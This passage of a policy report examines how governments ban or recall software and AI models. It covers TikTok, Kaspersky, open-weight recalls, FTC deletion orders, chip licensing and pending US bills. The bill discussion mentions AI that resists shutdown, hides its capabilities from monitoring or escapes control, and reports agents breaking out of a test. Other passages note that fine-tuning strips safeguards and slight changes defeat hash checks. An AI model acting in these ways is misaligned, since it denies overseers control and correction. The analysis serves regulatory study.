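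The law let the president delay the ban only once, for at most 90 days, and only after certifying to Congress that a buyer had emerged, that the sale was making significant progress and that binding agreements were in place. Trump never certified this. Instead, he issued five orders that together paused enforcement for just over a year. He said an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) called this a radical theory that let the president nullify an act of Congress whenever he found it inconvenient.

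The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ran out. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX together own 45% of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the law would treat the company as under a foreign adversary's control.

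Congress thus got much of what it wanted, a year late. But the law also requires a sale to rule out "any operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025), and it is less clear whether the deal does so. ByteDance reportedly licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and the law specifically mentions cooperation over that algorithm. However, the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and Trump ruled that the deal met the law's requirements.

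### How popularity weakens a ban

The US government enforced its ban on Kaspersky but not its ban on TikTok. Kaspersky had perhaps a million American customers, who could switch to another antivirus program in an afternoon. TikTok had 200 million users, many of whom had built an audience or a business there that they could not take elsewhere. Large majorities of both parties had voted for the TikTok law, but the outgoing Biden administration left its enforcement to Trump, who declined to enforce it even though he had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020.

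Trump probably had reasons to protect TikTok besides its popularity. He credited the app with helping him win young voters, and it became part of his trade negotiations with China. But these were reasons to protect it only because so many Americans used it.

The TikTok law was also easy to ignore because only the attorney general, who answers to the president, can enforce it. Italy's data-protection authority is independent of the government, and it kept ChatGPT offline even though the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the decision disproportionate. A legislature that wants a ban to survive public anger could have an independent regulator enforce it, or let someone other than the government ask a court to do so.

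Braithwaite warned that a regulator will not deter anyone if its only penalty is too drastic to use. The TikTok law came close to this by threatening to take the app from everyone at once. The government could have made the ban less abrupt by closing TikTok to new users first, as it did with Kaspersky. ByteDance would then have faced growing pressure to sell, while existing users would have lost nothing immediately.

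A ban usually hurts more people the longer the product has been on sale. A government with doubts about an AI model therefore has a political reason to act before release or soon afterwards, even though it has the least evidence of harm then.

### Where a government can apply a ban

Besides the methods used in these cases, a government can cut off software by blocking payments for it. The United States has required banks and card companies to block payments for illegal online gambling since 2006.

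| Point of control | What a ban there stops | What still gets through | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (ChatGPT) | The whole service in that country | Users who appear to be abroad | The provider and its customers |
| Network (Grok) | Ordinary access to a site | Users who circumvent the block, and access through other sites | Internet providers and users |
| App store (TikTok) | New downloads and updates | Installed copies and the website | New users, and stores that risk a fine |
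| Updates (Kaspersky) | Repairs and new features | Old copies, which slowly get worse | Existing users |
| Payment (online gambling) | Subscriptions and purchases | Free use and payments made abroad | Payment companies and paying customers |

An order to the provider is the most complete ban if the provider obeys. It is also the fairest, since the provider is responsible for the product. The other options are mainly useful when the provider is abroad and refuses, as DeepSeek did, but they shift the work and the legal risk to companies that have done nothing wrong. A network block can also cut off unrelated services that share an address with the banned one.

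A ban can be useful even if some people get round it. It can keep a company from collecting most Italians' data even if a few thousand people still use the service. But it is less useful for stopping criminals from using a model to plan cyberattacks, because they may be among the few who get round it.

Governments can combine these measures, as Congress did by covering both app stores and hosting companies. The right combination depends on how the software works. A payment ban would do little to a free chatbot but could badly hurt a developer that sells access to businesses. Cutting off updates works well against antivirus software but would do much less to a downloaded AI model, because copies of a model don't expire.

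## Published model weights and orders to delete a model

Italy, Indonesia and the Commerce Department could enforce their bans because some company still controlled access to the software or its updates. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company controls the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

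### Copies, hosts and derived models

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and can run without contacting the developer. The developer therefore can't change or remove it with an update, the way Tesla and Kaspersky did with their software. Any company with enough hardware can also sell access to its own copy, so a popular model soon has many hosts.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access to a model according to its abilities, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

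People also fine-tune the models they download (train them further on a smaller set of examples) or quantise them (store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

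*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads were of derived models that had been modified at least twice. A recall that named only the original model would not cover them.

### PGP and the first Llama

The US government faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, which soon spread abroad over the internet. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and in 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported PGP without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of printed books in the same way. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging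 anyone.

Zimmermann faced the threat of prison during the three-year investigation, but the investigation did not remove any copies of PGP. A penalty imposed after publication can only discourage future publication.

Meta had a similar experience in March 2023, after users leaked the weights of its first Llama model. It sent GitHub copyright notices to remove a tool for downloading the weights, but they were already circulating through file-sharing networks. Researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They took their public demonstration offline within days because of its cost and weak safeguards, but other programmers had already reproduced Alpaca from the published method. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with weights that almost anyone could download.

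### A hypothetical recall of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not make freely available models better at hacking. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The published model solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

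If an American or European regulator decided in December that 81% was still too dangerous and wanted to order a recall, it would first have to choose who should receive the order.

Moonshot could close its own apps and paid service and delete the official download page. It is based in China, so it might refuse, as DeepSeek did when Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop. Even if Moonshot obeyed, the copies people had already downloaded would keep working. The EU's power to request a recall has the same limit, since it is a power over the developer.

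It is hard to say how many copies there would be. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 11.7 million downloads of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, on Hugging Face by 23 May 2026. This differs from the number of copies because every request for the model's files counts as a download, including those from automated tests. But a company can download a model once and use it for thousands of customers, and the figure leaves out other sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

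The model hub Hugging Face is an American company and would probably obey an American order. It could remove the official files, use hashes to find exact copies, and take down derived models whose uploaders had named K3.1 Pro as the parent. An uploader who wanted to avoid the ban could leave out the parent's name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removal from such sites a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

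The regulator would also be a month late. Moonshot published the earlier Kimi K3 on 27 July, and a page on Hugging Face shows that another account had a full copy of 118 files by the end of the same day. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3 as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes about three and a half hours:

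1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 12,480 seconds.

K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 (2.8 trillion), so its files are probably about as large.

Cloud and hosting companies are the regulator's best target because the model is so large. At 1.56 terabytes, it needs at least 12 Nvidia H200s, a widely used data-centre chip that has 141 gigabytes of memory and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Few people can afford this, so most users depend on a company that runs the model for them. These companies are easy to find because they advertise the models they offer. One of them, Featherless, offers Kimi K3 and promises to keep no logs of its customers' requests. A regulator could order such a company to stop offering a model, but could not learn from its records what customers had already done with it.

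The order could not be enforced against hosts in China. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model also runs on two of Huawei's systems, so these hosts would not need American chips. A customer can also rent bare servers from an American cloud company and install the model without telling anyone. The cloud company generally doesn't inspect what its customers run, and many customers pay for that privacy.

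**Businesses.** Moonshot AI's official download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for running the model on one's own servers. A bank that had done this would probably delete the model if the law required it. Other companies might not know they were using it. In March 2026, users discovered that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, was derived from Kimi K2.5. Cursor had not mentioned this when it launched Composer 2. A company that bought a product like this would have no reason to think a ban on a Moonshot model applied to the product.

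Anyone with a large drive could keep a copy of K3.1 Pro, though hardly anyone could run it at home. To enforce a deletion order against private users, the government would have to make possession an offence and search people's computers. In its TikTok law, Congress chose not to penalise individual users at all.

| Who receives the order | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Its own service and the official downloads | Every copy already downloaded |
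| Model hubs | Easy downloads from hubs that obey | Foreign hubs, file-sharing networks, unlabelled derived models |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Access that domestic hosts advertise | Foreign hosts, private use of rented servers |
| Businesses | Use by firms that know they have the model | Hidden use, and products built on the model under another name |
| Private users | Open use by people who obey | Stored copies |

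Together, these orders would still make the model harder to find and more expensive to use, and most law-abiding people would stop using it. If the regulator were concerned that K3.1 Pro gave bad medical advice, this might be enough.

The recall would do much less against hackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes money and expertise. Those groups are also the most likely to have saved a copy and to have their own hardware, so the recall would be least effective against the people it was meant to stop.

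Recall statistics would also be misleading for model deletion. Retrieving 99% of a manufacturer's defective treadmills removes roughly 99% of the danger, but if a regulator deletes 9,900 of 10,000 copies of a model, any of the remaining 100 holders can publish it again, and the number of copies can return to 10,000 within days.

The regulator would also have to explain why it had picked K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Recalling K3.1 Pro alone would therefore take little away from hackers, even if every copy disappeared.

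A fine on Moonshot or a ban on its paid service would also leave the copies in place, though either might make the company more cautious about its next release if it did enough business in the regulator's country.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator has a better chance of getting a model deleted when one company holds all the copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with data they should not have used.

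Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, used faces from those photos to develop technology it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required the company to delete the photos of former users and, within 90 days, any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with its users' facial data.

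The order did not include a fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for its first breach of the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, deleting the model took away some of what the company had gained from the breach. In the deterrence condition p × F > G, the order reduces the gain, G, whereas a fine would have raised F. But this works only if the model is still valuable when the order arrives. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said its newest model, from September 2020, did not use the Ever data, so the order probably took away little of value.

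The company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had obeyed. The FTC relies on such statements because nobody has a good way to check that a model no longer exists. An inspector can watch a company destroy 500 treadmills and compare the number with its sales records, but a company that deletes a model in front of an inspector may still have another copy in a backup, on an employee's laptop or on a rented server in another country. The company could also have used the old model to train a new one, which would keep much of what the old one had learned.

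Testing the company's newer models helps a little, because statistical tests can sometimes suggest that a model was trained on a particular photo. But the tester needs the photo, and the same order required the company to delete many of the photos.

The FTC can make lying riskier for a company. Its orders usually last 20 years and let it demand records and interview staff. Each violation of an order can bring a fine of more than $50,000, although the FTC could not fine the company for the original breach. An employee who knows about a hidden copy can also report it. These measures are probably enough for an established company with a reputation and many employees. They would be a weak safeguard against a small group that wanted to keep a dangerous model. A sworn statement from Moonshot could cover only Moonshot's own copies.

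### Rite Aid's five-year ban

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the closest American example of a regulator banning a use of AI as a sanction. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. It also alleged that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

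In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models it had developed from them, and tell the companies it had shared them with to do the same. To use a similar system after that, it would first need a programme to test the system's accuracy and control the risks.

The ban applied to Rite Aid, which had used the technology, and the suppliers could still sell it to other shops. This was reasonable if the main fault was how Rite Aid had used the system. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had barely trained staff and had let them add poor-quality images.

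Regulators can also check compliance with a use ban more easily than they can check deletion. Facial recognition in a shop needs cameras, software contracts and employees who respond to alerts, and a wrongly accused customer may complain. A regulator could watch for similar signs if it banned the use of an AI model to screen job applicants but allowed other uses.

The ban had little immediate effect on Rite Aid, which had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The company was also bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left. The order showed other retailers that they could lose a technology by using it carelessly, but the lack of a fine may have weakened the deterrent.

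### Rytr and the FTC's change of course

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing assistant could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review full of invented facts. The FTC argued that the tool could flood the internet with fake reviews. Its order, which became final that December, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials.

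Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. He became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House called in its AI Action Plan for a review of earlier FTC orders and changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation.

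The order lasted only a year. A developer facing a long ban in the United States therefore has some reason to wait and see whether the next administration lifts it, whereas a fine it has already paid is rarely refunded.

Deletion is harder to undo than a deployment ban. When the FTC reversed its decision, Rytr could offer its service again, but the agency could not have restored Everalbum's model once the company had destroyed it. A regulator that is unsure of its case could order the developer to stop using a model and leave an encrypted copy with a third party until any appeal is over. The stored copy might leak, so this would be more suitable for a model trained on data the developer should not have used than for one that could help someone make a weapon.

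### Acting before publication

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every precaution taken before release matters more because release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers use specific, testable criteria to decide whether they can publish weights safely, and defer publication if they can't.

Such a test has to cover modified versions of the model as well as the one the developer ships, because users can remove its safeguards. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assessed how well the model resisted tampering. It found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how needed for biological work. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models scored about the same.

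That result is reassuring about one release but shows a problem with judging each release by what it adds. If rival open models are already about as capable, each developer can truthfully say that publishing another makes little difference. Yet a series of releases that each add almost nothing can add up to a large increase in the capability of the models anyone can download. To stop this, a regulator would have to set a fixed limit on dangerous abilities and apply it to every developer at about the same time.

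Removing dangerous material from the training data could make some releases safer. Casper and colleagues report that this significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in several experiments, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's hacking score by only 9.5 percentage points.

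Staged release gives a regulator time to act. The developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot AI did this on a small scale. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model was available through Moonshot's service from its announcement on 23 October, and the weights were due by 4 November. During those 12 days, an order to Moonshot could still have stopped the model completely, because it was a hosted model. A law could require a longer period, perhaps three months for the most capable models.

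K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. Blocking K3.1 Pro's release would have kept a model with an 81% hacking score off the internet. But K3, which scored 33.3%, would still have been available, and anyone who could afford to repeat the further training could have started from it. Only a government with real influence over Moonshot could have blocked the release, which in practice means China, or an agreement that includes China.

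### Duties on hosts

Large models need large computers, so several proposals would place duties on the companies that own those computers. Perez wants regulators to have emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and wants everyone who runs part of an AI agent to be able to halt it. Other proposals would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.

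*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models while they run. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but these count as ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a company with a state's resources behind it, and fine-tuning defeats restrictions built into the model itself. These measures mostly do not cover models that people run on their own computers.

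Duties on hosts would make a recall of K3.1 Pro much more effective among ordinary users, but this effect will probably weaken over time. Developers keep fitting similar abilities into smaller models, and Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters already account for about three quarters of downloads. Many models of that size run on a good laptop.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

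A more ambitious idea is to put the control in the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each advanced AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor all data going in and out. The second processor could block certain large computations unless the owner had a current licence. It could also require regular software updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if an update did not arrive. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

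This would restore something like the connection that published weights lack. A regulator could decline to renew the licence of a company that ran a banned model, and the company's chips would stop running large jobs when the licence expired. The regulator would not have to find the copies, because a copy cannot run without a computer.

However, the second processor would have to recognise a banned model to block it and allow the rest. Hashes would identify only exact copies, so someone could get past the check by fine-tuning the model slightly. The regulator might then have to allow only approved models on large groups of chips, which would be much more intrusive than the original ban.

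The system does not exist yet either. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also think the method could govern only the most advanced AI. Chips already in use would lack the device, and manufacturers outside the agreement, perhaps including Huawei, could sell chips without it. A government that could switch off chips remotely might also abuse the power, which is one reason the proposal would let several countries share control of the rules.

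The same hardware could support a compromise between hosted and open models. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they worked only on specific devices. A hospital could then run the model privately in its own building, and the developer could require the safeguards to stay on. If the hospital's permission to run the model had an expiry date, the developer could stop renewing it when a regulator ordered a recall. However, the hospital could not freely examine or modify the model.

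### The case for open release

A ban on publishing model weights would sacrifice several benefits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that open weights let organisations keep their data private, adapt models to neglected languages and fields, reproduce research and audit models independently. They also reduce dependence on a few companies. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let outside researchers do safety research on a near-frontier model.

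Many users benefit when a model is hard to recall. A company in Brazil running an open model on its own servers did not have to worry about a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5. Anyone who distrusts the American or Chinese government can more safely build on a model that neither can switch off.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open models may not reduce the danger. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, and contrasts them with the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium. If governments restrict open models without other safeguards, the paper argues, users will move to less visible copies and less transparent suppliers, and poorer countries will depend more on foreign infrastructure. It recommends controlling hardware and testing models for safety before release.

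The usual reply is that governments need to withhold only the most dangerous models. *MAIAM* would allow open release of all models below its top capability tier. This would preserve most of the benefits of open release, since a clinic translating leaflets into Quechua doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software. Researchers could study the withheld models through supervised access, but they would need the developer's permission.

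How much blocking a release would achieve depends on how quickly open models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones. If one country blocks a release and a developer elsewhere publishes a similar model eight months later, the block has delayed access to those capabilities by eight months. The delay could help a great deal if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find, but very little if nobody uses it.

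A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. If a regulator blocks a safe model, it can let the developer publish it next month, and a month's benefits are lost. This is a good argument for a short block on a model with a specific, tested danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, but not for blocking every powerful open model indefinitely. The lost benefits would keep growing while the regulator waited for a proof of safety that nobody knows how to give.

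## Bills that would let the US government block a model

No American law written for frontier models lets a regulator block a dangerous one, even briefly. The states that regulate these models rely on fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

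The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

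Several bills in Congress would let the federal government block AI models, a power that the state laws leave out. The bills are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest models.

### What would lead to a ban

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

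The oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (full text in AGORA, 2025), would ban a model if its developer refused to cooperate with testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

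This ban would end as soon as the developer cooperated, whatever the tests found. The department would report the risks to the developer, but the bill gives nobody the power to block a model that did badly. A developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could release its model the same week it learned that the model readily helps terrorists. The sponsors seem to have intended the bill as a first step, since the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days.

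Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would close that loophole with pre-market approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers of advanced models would need approval before each release, and that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave releases alone and give the government a power to use once something had gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents it covers:

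- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- concealment of a capability from monitoring;
- a loss of control.

Developers would also have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let the government act on predicted harm. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would require models to meet the government's safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes a "targeted emergency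 authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Of these bills, the FRONTIER Act sets the most explicit standard for judging a forecast of harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a listed cause, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

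A model might have $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass a test that compares expected benefits with expected damage. At a 3% chance, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, so an assessor could defend either result.

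The July text also excludes information that people can already get in similar form, unless their only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not qualify for this exclusion just by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, an argument that made up much of Anthropic's defence in June 2026. This limit partly addresses the problem of many releases that each add only a little danger.

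This bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and both make that threshold hard to lower. The July text lets officials only raise it, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires Congress to approve any new definition. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, neither bill will cover those models until Congress acts.

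### Who decides

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would decide when to intervene, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the Office of Congressman Lieu. A single official can act quickly, but the president can fire the secretary, so a developer in a political dispute with the White House would have reason to fear intervention.

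In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a separate bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of a developer's precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

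Anthropic would involve a court earlier. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) set out remedies that an agency might pursue against a developer, including fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to sue to obtain any of these. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Anthropic's later draft bill gives the decision to a federal judge. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

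The framework also suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if:

- the developer had not completed and published a required report or evaluation;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

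This restriction would protect developers from an official with a grudge. But if government scientists discovered that a model could design a pathogen, and the evaluator hired by the developer had missed it, the agency could not seek a ban based on its own scientists' findings. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by having a government agency eventually carry out the independent evaluations itself.

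The FRONTIER Act also relies on private evaluators, and would discipline them by revoking their licences. The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months. The evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Evaluators need a reason like this to be strict, because developers pay them. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies, but the government would have to find enough experts.

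The speed of any official's response also depends on when they learn of the danger. Under the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a secretary learned of something like the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, it would be too late to stop much of it.

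| Proposal | What leads to a ban | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer refuses to cooperate with testing | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident, including loss of control | Homeland Security secretary | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate talks | The government judges a model unsafe | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Stalled in September, with no published text |
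| Anthropic's draft bill | A risk of catastrophe | A federal judge | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government finds a model dangerous | The federal government | Trahan's revision lacks Obernolte's formal support |
| SAFE AI Act | A model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | Draft text published in December |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has no approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in December |

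### What the daily penalties would cost

A ban needs a penalty for developers that ignore it, and most of the published fines are daily. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would fine developers up to $2 million a day for lacking the required means of shutting a model down, and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and reporting rules. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without registering, but the fine for doing so is only $10,000 a day.

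A hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day ($50 billion ÷ 365).

| Daily penalty | Share of a day's revenue | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.007% | $3.65 million |
| $1 million | 0.7% | $365 million |
| $2 million | 1.5% | $730 million |
| $20 million | 15% | $7.3 billion |

The maximum SB 53 fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of this developer's revenue. The $20 million daily penalty is much larger and would reach $1.5 billion after 75 days. That is 3% of the developer's yearly revenue, the most the EU could fine it for refusing to withdraw a model.

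Whether even $20 million a day is enough depends on what the developer would lose by obeying. Let R be its daily revenue, s the share that comes from the banned model, m the profit margin on that share, and D the daily penalty. Defying the order is cheaper than obeying it when

s × m × R > D.

If the model brings in half the revenue at a 30% margin, the developer earns 0.5 × 0.3 × $137 million, or about $20.5 million a day, from keeping it online. The largest penalty in any of these bills would roughly cancel that profit. A penalty of $1 million a day would be too small to cancel the profit from any model that brought in more than about 2.4% of the revenue at the same margin.

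The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's penalty of at least $1 million a day is more effective than this suggests, because a developer can avoid it by joining the testing programme, without taking the model offline. Joining would take staff time and carry some risk that secrets leak, but few developers would pay $365 million a year to avoid that.

A developer that defied a ban could face fines for contempt of court on top of the daily penalty. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to enforce the transparency rules, and a judge can keep raising the fines until the company obeys.

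Fixed penalties also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A company earning $500 million a year takes in $1.37 million a day, so one day's maximum penalty would equal about 15 days of its revenue, compared with 15% of one day's revenue for the larger developer. Anthropic's framework instead recommends penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

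### Internal use and published weights

A ban on release alone, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would not have covered OpenAI's internal test. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The developer would still have to answer the Energy Department's questions about a system in training. If it refused, it would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day but could keep using the system internally.

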